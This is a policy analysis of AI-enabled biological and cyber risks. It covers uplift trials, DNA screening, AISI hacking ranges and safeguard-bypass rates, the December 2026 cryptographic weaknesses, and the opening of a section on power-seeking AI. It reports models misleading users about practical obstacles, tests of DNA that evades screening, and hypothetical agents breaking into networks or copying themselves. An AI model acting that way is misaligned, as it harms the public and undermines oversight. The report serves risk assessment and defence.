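Some researchers think even the tacit knowledge barrier is overrated. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work from written sources, but it is little evidence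 of how many others tried and gave up, and it involved chemistry rather than biology.

Active Site's trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. It supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a terrorist would have to find, but its participants were students with fixed hours and no accomplices. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect, and recommends running one every six months.

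### Help for experts

AI companies run most of the tests of expert uplift, on their own models. Anthropic's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It passes the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

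Anthropic is not certain whether Mythos 5.1 passes the lower threshold, but protects it as if it does. Active Site's results alone would not justify this, but Anthropic does it partly as a precaution and partly because the model is over a year newer than what Active Site tested. On one virology test, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22.

The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher threshold. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with its help gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. They found it strong in logistics and literature review, but it rarely produced new ideas. Some of its figures were guesses, and until challenged, it told users that practical obstacles wouldn't matter. Users who didn't know the subject carried forward errors that more knowledgeable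 users tended to catch.

A more worrying result came from a defensive exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. If the same holds for weapons, a group that can't recruit the right specialist may not need one, though five teams are too few to prove it.

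In June 2026, Anthropic called its finding that its earlier model Mythos 5 fell below the higher threshold "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November results for Mythos 5.2, which show a modest further gain. Graders estimated that a team would need 15 working days to reproduce the model's plan without its help, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision but doubts that its methods would give advance warning of a sudden leap in capability.

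Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute have also had mixed results. Models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had warned a week earlier that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

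### Specialised design models

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, rather than ordinary text. Scientists use them to design drugs and industrial enzymes. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used one to design complete, working viruses that infect only bacteria.

These tools could make the worst possible attack more harmful, whereas language models mostly increase the number of people who might attempt one. The Belfer Center calls AI-assisted pathogen design the threat with the gravest consequences, but a longer-term one. A RAND team led by Steph Guerra came to a similar view in August 2026. "Luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed," Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

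Guerra worries more about the design tools that universities publish openly than about drug companies' tools, which are usually private already. RAND wants tiered access, in which anyone can use harmless data but only legitimate scientists can use the data most easily misused. This would burden honest researchers, especially those at little-known institutions. Language models are also starting to operate design tools for their users, so the distinction between chatbots that novices can use and tools that require expertise may not last.

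### What users have asked for

*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found users seeking help with research that could have led to biological weapons. One group wanted a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) said there were five such cases, all involving scientists. One spent weeks trying to adapt bird flu to spread better between people.

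None of this proves that anyone was building a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens already threaten public health, and that a military link doesn't make research offensive, since the US military funds similar work to protect its troops. Some users hid their location to get round Anthropic's restrictions on certain countries, but they might have done so either to keep a weapons programme secret or just to use the best available tool for their careers.

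The cases suggest that testers should pay more attention to expert users, because the people Anthropic caught already had laboratories and training. They also show that one company's safeguards can achieve little on their own. When Claude refused the chikungunya request, the group took it to another company's model with weaker protections. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, noted that no US policy requires developers to check their models for biological risks. Federal testing is voluntary, and the newer pre-release review covers only hacking.

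### The Viral Uplift exercises

RAND's Viral Uplift games, which used the Day After format, asked what officials would do once prevention had failed. The AI-generated virus behind the pandemic escapes by accident, and several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues found that the players' advice turned on four judgments:

- whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely
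- whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them
- what would count as escalation, and what would deter an adversary
- how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

Evidence can help most with the first of these. If AI merely strengthens existing threats, officials can expand existing programmes. But if it lets many more people make new agents, lists of known pathogens and suspects will lose much of their value. The uplift studies so far are more consistent with AI strengthening existing threats, but they gave participants limited time and mostly tested older models.

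Restricting AI models and monitoring people are partly complementary, because tracking suspects won't reveal someone with no record, and a user can get around restrictions on American models by downloading a foreign one. Participants asked for both, including better intelligence and monitoring of who is acquiring biological weapons.

Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A game that starts with a pandemic tends to produce that answer. But someone who couldn't settle the four arguments would also choose it, because officials need to know about an outbreak quickly whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal.

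### The Munich exercise

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran a similar exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes the scenario, in which an apocalyptic group called KILL-9 poses as a biotechnology startup to buy equipment and synthetic DNA. The group uses AI design tools to engineer a virus and releases it in several cities at once. Thirteen months after the outbreak is detected, more than 60 million people are dead and vaccine distribution is just beginning.

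The 14 participants, who came from government, industry and research, found this plausible, and none wanted to wait and see. They disagreed about who would gain most from AI. One argued that governments seldom lack the expertise to make biological weapons, so AI would add less to their programmes. Another thought AI would mainly help small groups attack and help governments defend themselves by speeding up detection and vaccine development. Several insisted that getting materials and knowing how to handle them would remain hard. Others imagined a user describing a goal to a language model, which would then direct design tools and a robotic laboratory with little human involvement.

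For prevention, the group preferred managed access, under which users of the most powerful design tools would have to prove who they are and why they need them. It was less sure about building automatic checks into the tools. One participant said the existing checks "aren't very good".

The group praised the synthetic DNA industry's voluntary screening as a model for others, but two of the 14 worked for Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, so they had an interest in that praise. Officials can still use NTI's scenario to check a plan by asking at which point each defence would have stopped KILL-9 or limited the deaths.

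### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A careful company compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is genuine. This screening matters more as AI improves, because making DNA is one of the steps where a design on a computer must become a physical object.

No federal law requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Biden administration wrote a framework requiring researchers with federal grants to buy from companies that screen, and it took effect in late April 2025. On May 5, Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office missed the August deadline and had not released a new version by early 2026. The same order halted federal funding for some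 dangerous research on pathogens until officials wrote a new policy. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, but the White House also missed its deadline for that policy.

The more ambitious AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for every institution with federal research money to use companies that screen DNA orders, for enforcement of screening instead of reliance on companies' word, and for a way for these companies to warn each other about suspicious customers. The plan depended largely on the office that was late with the framework. In September 2026 Gounder still counted DNA screening and the rules for risky research among the gaps in American defences.

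Even the Action Plan's version would have missed KILL-9, which posed as a private startup and didn't need a federal grant. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would have the Commerce Department write screening rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA. Such a law would need regular updating, since AI may also help people disguise orders. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA that would both pass screening and work, the model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. The company doubts that the test reliably predicts laboratory results.

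### Early detection

A small delay in noticing an epidemic makes a large difference. If infections double every three days, officials who notice an outbreak two weeks sooner face about a twenty-fifth as many cases.

The government has several systems that could detect a biological attack. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects data on viruses in sewage from around the country and tests nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at major airports. The Department of Homeland Security has run BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than 30 cities, since 2003. BioWatch can take up to 36 hours to produce a result.

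Most of this testing looks for germs on a list, which wouldn't include a newly designed virus. Laboratories can instead read all the genetic material in a sample and search for anything unfamiliar or suddenly common, but that costs more and produces a great deal of data to interpret. Yet for fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting the sewage programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Gounder also reports that a new agreement on biodefense and pandemics could shift as much as $2 billion from the National Institutes of Health to the Pentagon.

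### Stockpiles, vaccines and masks

The Department of Health and Human Services runs the Strategic National Stockpile, which holds medicines and equipment for emergencies, including enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country. The vaccine is a good defence against a smallpox attack, so a sophisticated attacker has a reason to use something else.

The government would have to develop a vaccine against a new agent during the emergency. The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. That vaccine used messenger RNA, which suits emergencies because manufacturers can adapt it to a new virus by changing the genetic instructions. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that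 such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that other technologies are safer. Even if Kennedy were right about ordinary flu seasons, the decision gave up speed, which matters most in the first months of a pandemic.

A good respirator filters out an airborne virus whether or not anyone has identified it, so it protects people in the months before a vaccine arrives. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. To keep American factories open, the 2021 infrastructure law made three federal departments buy American-made protective equipment on contracts of at least two years. But hospitals can still buy the cheapest imports, so the factories have too few customers between emergencies. Reusable respirators would ease the problem because they last for months, and planners could give them to power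 and water system operators as well as nurses.

### Attribution

After a biological attack, the president would want to know who was responsible before retaliating. The FBI leads investigations of such attacks, and the National Bioforensic Analysis Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, examines the biological evidence.

The best American precedent, the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people, isn't encouraging. The FBI took more than eight years to close the case. It concluded that the sender was an Army scientist, who had died before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax had come from.

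Signs of engineering in a virus would show investigators that someone had altered it, but not who did it or whether they released it deliberately. The players in Viral Uplift faced an accident, and a president who mistook an accident for an attack might start a war. AI could make some cases easier to solve, since an AI company may have a record of the attacker's questions, as Anthropic did in its five cases. But an attacker who ran an open model on their own computer would leave no such record with any company.

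### Natural outbreaks and state programmes

A sceptic can reasonably argue that the attention to AI is misplaced. The anthrax letters killed five people, while COVID-19 has killed more than seven million by official counts. Governments are also far better equipped than terrorists to make biological weapons. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to work on them after signing the treaty that bans them, and the State Department believes Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes.

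The usual reply is that the same defences work against all of these. That is mostly true, but not for every item in the plan:

| Defence | Natural outbreak | Small group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA order screening | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Early detection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stockpiled drugs and vaccines | For known diseases | For known agents | Least likely |
| Rapid vaccine development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
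| Respirators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution | Helps find the source | Yes | Yes, and may deter |

A government can make its own DNA, so it has little reason to fear screening. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) similarly argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Attribution helps deter an attack, as does a country's ability to withstand one, because an adversary gains less from a weapon that does little damage.

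Even an official who thinks AI adds nothing to the danger should therefore want better detection, faster vaccines and more respirators, and need not wait for another laboratory trial before paying for them. AI affects how much to buy, since an attacker could release a virus in several cities at once, as KILL-9 did, and could choose one that existing drugs don't treat. The case for screening depends more than the others on whether small groups are a serious threat. Screening is also cheap, and many of the larger sellers already do it voluntarily, so a legal requirement would mainly burden the companies that don't.

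## AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure

Help from AI leads to real attacks more easily in hacking than in biology, because a hacker doesn't need a laboratory or a supply of DNA. A hacker can also attack a power company's computers from another country, then try the same program on a thousand other companies with little extra work. The damage is usually easier to repair than in a biological attack, though, because engineers can restore a computer from a backup.

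### Why infrastructure is exposed

Utilities run their machinery with operational technology, the controllers that open valves, set pump speeds and trip circuit breakers. Owners expect this equipment to last for decades, and much of it dates from a time when nobody outside the plant could connect to it. As a result, many controllers execute any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it. Operators later connected them to office networks and the internet to reduce site visits. Updating them is difficult because it may mean stopping the plant.

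Private companies own most American infrastructure, and they base their security spending mainly on their own potential losses. In May 2021 criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's business network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company shut down its pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, for about five days. It paid a $4.4 million ransom, but much of the harm fell on drivers who couldn't find fuel.

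Many operators are also small. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people and can't afford a security specialist. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. That type of controller came with the default password "1111". Staff switched to manual operation, and customers did not lose water.

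A failure in one sector can spread to another. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped some of the equipment that delivers natural gas. Gas-fired power stations then ran short of fuel, which made the blackouts worse. RAND explored deliberate attacks of this kind in Inverted Rook, a 2024 wargame it ran for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Sociable's *The US is unprepared for attacks on critical infrastructure*.

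### What AI changes

An intruder has to get into a network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine to reach something valuable. Most attempts along the way fail, and a skilled person used to have to read each error message and decide what to try next. An AI agent can now do much of that work, on many networks at once and at any hour. This makes small targets worthwhile, such as a town's water system that may not justify a week of an expert's time but could justify a few dollars of computing.

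The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this ability by estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the earlier rate.

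There is much less evidence that AI makes lasting damage easier. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategists' expectations. He attributes this to three characteristics of such operations and thinks AI will change some more than others. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, for example, hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers, but crews restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. To keep a city without power for weeks, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that is slow to replace, or break in again faster than crews could restore power.

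AI models have made some progress in attacking industrial systems. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No earlier model had completed it. In July 2026 the Energy Department announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for evaluating language models and AI agents in power systems (Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026)). The testbed should help officials learn how much of this ability carries over to realistic grid equipment.

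### The British network test

The strongest evidence about office networks comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models practise attacks. It has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in.

| Model | Range | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
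| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). By the formula used earlier for tabletop exercises, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range at 78% or higher, with 95% confidence. This bound is more meaningful than the one for RAND's games because AISI repeated the same test under the same conditions.

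Those conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave them a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). With no security team, the models could set off alarms without being stopped. Even so, these advantages don't easily explain the progress since April, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. The attacks were also cheap enough to repeat many times. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

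Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, which suggests that the best-protected systems are still difficult targets, even for a model that does very well in simulations.

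A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in September that Astra had reached the threshold, and the company at first gave only trusted testers the model's strongest cyber functions (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

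Ordinary users get a model with safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The safeguards probably do better than that, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI watches risky accounts more closely. An attack also usually needs many forbidden steps, so a single answer may not get the attacker far.

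### Attacks outside the laboratory

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or buying illicit access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

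On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. A campaign against a power company may never cause an outage, so the warning is better evidence of attackers' intent than of their capabilities. Together, the two warnings show that criminals have used AI in real attacks, which the laboratory tests could not establish.

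Officials and companies had predicted the rise in attacks. In June, intelligence agencies from five allied countries said that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter that named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Several signatories sell the defensive tools that such a letter encourages people to buy, but the NCSC's findings a few months later support their prediction of more attacks.

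The attackers in the NCSC's account mostly lacked the best models. How long they will lack them depends largely on the progress of open models, which anyone can run without safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests of hacking ability, open models were six to ten months behind the best models. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI cautions that open models may not make the same jump in ability as Mythos Preview. If they do, criminals could have models with roughly Astra's abilities in 2027.

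### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. Such early access is among the most useful preparations available, because defenders can fix flaws before attackers learn of them. But it helps only the organisations that receive it, and CISA was not initially one of them.

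Repair has been much slower than discovery. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic or its partners had reported to the software's maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher because the list can lag behind repairs, but many maintainers are volunteers who can't read thousands of reports.

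After a maintainer writes a fix, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it. AI can help at each stage, and according to the August letter, it was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026. A large software company can produce fixes at that pace more easily than a rural hospital can install them.

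The danger is smaller than the total number of software flaws suggests. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 had been recorded that year, over twice as many as in all of 2025, but VulnCheck found that attackers still exploited only about 1.4% of them. Defenders can therefore concentrate on that minority, provided someone quickly tells them which flaws attackers are using.

### Section 2 of the June 2026 order

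Trump gave agencies several jobs of this kind in section 2 of his June 2026 order. The order sets these deadlines:

| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of classified and military networks | Committee on National Security Systems; Department of War | July 2 |
| Issue directives and guidance for civilian agencies, and widen access to defensive tools | CISA | July 2 |
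| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | July 2 |
| Look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
| Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |

The clearinghouse could do the most to close the gap between discovering flaws and repairing them. Its staff would coordinate the companies and agencies that scan software, so that they don't overwhelm volunteer maintainers with duplicate reports. They would also confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the patches. But participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators, and the clearinghouse can't install patches at facilities such as water plants. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*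 (Austin and Barsky, 2026) advised operators to follow the clearinghouse's development because it might give them better tools and services.

CISA must help state and local authorities and small operators get tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A hospital with one overworked IT technician would get little from access to a frontier model, because it also needs someone to run the model, check the findings and make the repairs. That costs more than a licence, and the order provides no new money.

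The order also does not require agencies to tell the public what they have delivered, so outsiders have to piece together progress from separate announcements. In October the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department's testing centre and other agencies published advice on preparing for AI-related incidents (NSA (2026)). Advice helps organisations that have staff to follow it. For the small operators the order singles out, a better measure of progress would be how many now have a working tool and how many flaws they have fixed with it.

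### The national response plan and CISA's staff

The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan covers what the federal government does after a serious attack. CISA helps victims recover, the FBI pursues the attackers, and intelligence officials work out what is happening. Agencies form a joint coordination group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy, or public health and safety. That definition gives US officials an advantage over the European officials in RAND's exercises, who lost time arguing about whether they faced a crisis.

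The plan fits one large attack better than hundreds of small ones. If AI agents disrupted 300 water systems at once, each case might be too small to count as significant, and CISA would have too few people to visit them all. A coordination group that took a day to assemble would meet long after an attack as fast as the fastest run on Zero Energy had ended. CISA published a draft update of the plan in December 2024, and the 2025 AI Action Plan calls for the agency to add AI to its response playbooks.

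CISA also has fewer people to carry out any plan. It had about 3,400 employees in January 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of that year. In September 2025 it stopped funding a centre that passed warnings to state and local governments and helped them respond to attacks. The new hiring routes in Trump's order may bring some specialists into government, but local utilities will need time to know and trust them as they did the people who left.

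### Exercises about cyberattacks

RAND has run Cyber Surprise, its Day After scenario about AI-enabled hacking, six times. The players act as Cabinet members, so the games can reveal disagreements about retaliation or restricting an AI model, but they can't show whether a utility could restart its pumps.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, took a different approach in July 2026 with *Red Kraken*, which describes a tabletop exercise set in summer 2027. Members of two House committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The agent could respond to the players' decisions, an advantage over RAND's pre-written second turns, but because it was trained on past operations, it may be a poor guide to new ones. Including lawmakers was sensible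 because Congress would have to fund many of the remedies.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In December 2026 the government had to respond to a real but slow-moving AI-related danger to infrastructure. The danger concerned public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets anyone check a digital signature. Utilities depend on it to keep remote connections private and to confirm that software updates come from the manufacturer. The most common systems, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse.

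A large quantum computer could reverse them, so NIST published replacements in 2024, known as post-quantum standards, and organisations had begun to switch. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to switch faster. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), agencies had until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition.

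Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies confirmed in the statement that the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no ordinary software patch can remove them. The new post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses.

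*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the American government passed the news to Britain through classified channels. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, said that the government or the labs had also briefed his firm, and he called the matter "a big deal".

On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new standards. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards, because AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Many people reasonably assumed that the two announcements concerned the same discovery. The NCSC said on December 3 that they did not, and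 the companies confirmed this on December 5.

### What agencies advised and what stayed secret

The NSA told operators to list every place where they use public-key cryptography, move web services to a newer security protocol and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. It suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Existing rules required new purchases for national security systems to be quantum-resistant from January 1, 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to quantum-resistant cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

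The switch is more urgent because of data sent before it happens. According to the NSA, adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and switching will not protect the messages they have recorded. In a test proposed by the mathematician Michele Mosca, *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch, and *z* the years until someone can break the old system. The data is at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*. A utility that needs four years to switch, and whose network plans must stay secret for ten, is safe only if nobody can break its encryption for 14 years. The new discoveries may have made *z* smaller, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

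The companies and agencies have not said which algorithms are weak, or how or exactly when the models found the weaknesses. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very widely used, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But Matishak and Martin point out that none of the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove is approved for national security systems. The agency might therefore have wanted them removed anyway.

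Secrecy has a good justification, since naming an algorithm would tell every rival laboratory which one to target with its own models. But it also makes it harder for an operator with thousands of old devices to decide which to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, published only a short statement that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the secret findings. He fears that a rushed switch, without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000 computer upgrades, will take important systems offline.

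### How ready the government was

Some parts of the response worked well. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently knew whom in government to contact, unlike the worried employees in the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024. Replacement standards were ready because officials had spent years preparing for quantum computers, though few of them had this threat in mind. The cryptographer Matthew Green had noted in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the switch to new standards was already under way (quoted in Willison, 2026).

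The public messages were much worse. On December 2 the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems", while a joint statement from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, because the NSA's warning was about the coming years and the joint statement was about the coming weeks, but nobody explained that. Cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. By Saturday an anonymous US official was telling reporters that people didn't need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

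A playbook could have prevented much of this at very little cost. It would have named one agency to speak first and included a plain answer on whether people's bank accounts were safe. The NCSC's technology chief gave such an answer on December 3, when he said the public should not worry about their bank accounts and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

The episode was also an easy test in some respects. Officials had time to consult the companies, those who found the weaknesses wanted to help, and no attacker was known to be using them. A foreign laboratory that made the same discovery would have no reason to tell the US government. The companies noted that labs outside the United States are also doing this research.

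### Whether ordinary security is enough

The NCSC's November findings support the reassuring view that operators should follow longstanding security advice to install patches, require more than a password and keep controllers off the public internet. Aliquippa and Colonial both lacked basic protections like these. The opposing view is that attackers now move faster than defenders can fix vulnerabilities.

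A hypothetical example shows where each view is right. Suppose a new patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and attackers need *a* days to build a working attack. An operator installs patches every *T* days, and new patches are equally likely to be released at any point between installations. If *a* is less than *T*, the operator is exposed for an average of (*T* − *a*)²/(2*T*) days per patch. Suppose AI cuts *a* from 20 days to one.

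| Operator installs patches every | Average exposure, 20-day attackers | Average exposure, one-day attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | none | 2.6 days |
| 30 days | 1.7 days | 14 days |
| 365 days | 163 days | 182 days |

Faster attackers increase the exposure of an operator that patches monthly more than eightfold. That operator can undo most of the increase by patching weekly, which is ordinary security practice done faster. For an operator that patches once a year, as many owners of control systems do, exposure rises by only about a tenth, because it was already exposed for nearly half the year. That operator has to protect itself by keeping attackers from reaching the controllers.

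Patching can't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and on Zero Energy the models found attack paths that nobody had planted. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the test, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now. This is consistent with the NCSC's November findings, which described the attacks criminals were making with weaker models. Ordinary security practice seems enough against most of today's attackers where operators follow it, but it probably won't be enough against every attacker once models like Astra are widely available without safeguards.

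Operators therefore also need to be able to keep services running after an attack succeeds. In Ukraine and Aliquippa, operators limited the damage because they could still run the equipment by hand. Many utilities have cut the staff who know how to do this. Utilities can train staff and rehearse manual operation without any new federal tool, though the smallest would need help paying for the extra shifts.

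## Power-seeking AI and loss of control

In the cyberattacks that officials reported in autumn 2026, people used AI as a tool, but planners also have to prepare for attacks that nobody ordered. An AI agent might break into a network or copy itself to other computers to finish a task, and its developer might find out only when the victim complained.

### Four problems that can look alike

A power-seeking AI system tries to gain resources, access or influence that its operators did not intend it to have. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Either can happen without the other. An agent that gives itself an extra password is seeking power, but its operators keep control if they notice and switch it off. A bank can lose control of trading software that isn't seeking power if a fault spreads through it faster than staff can react.

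Misuse and ordinary malfunction are different again. Imagine an AI agent that buys spare parts for a water utility:

| What happens | Name for it |
|---|---|
| A thief instructs the agent to pay money into his account | Misuse |
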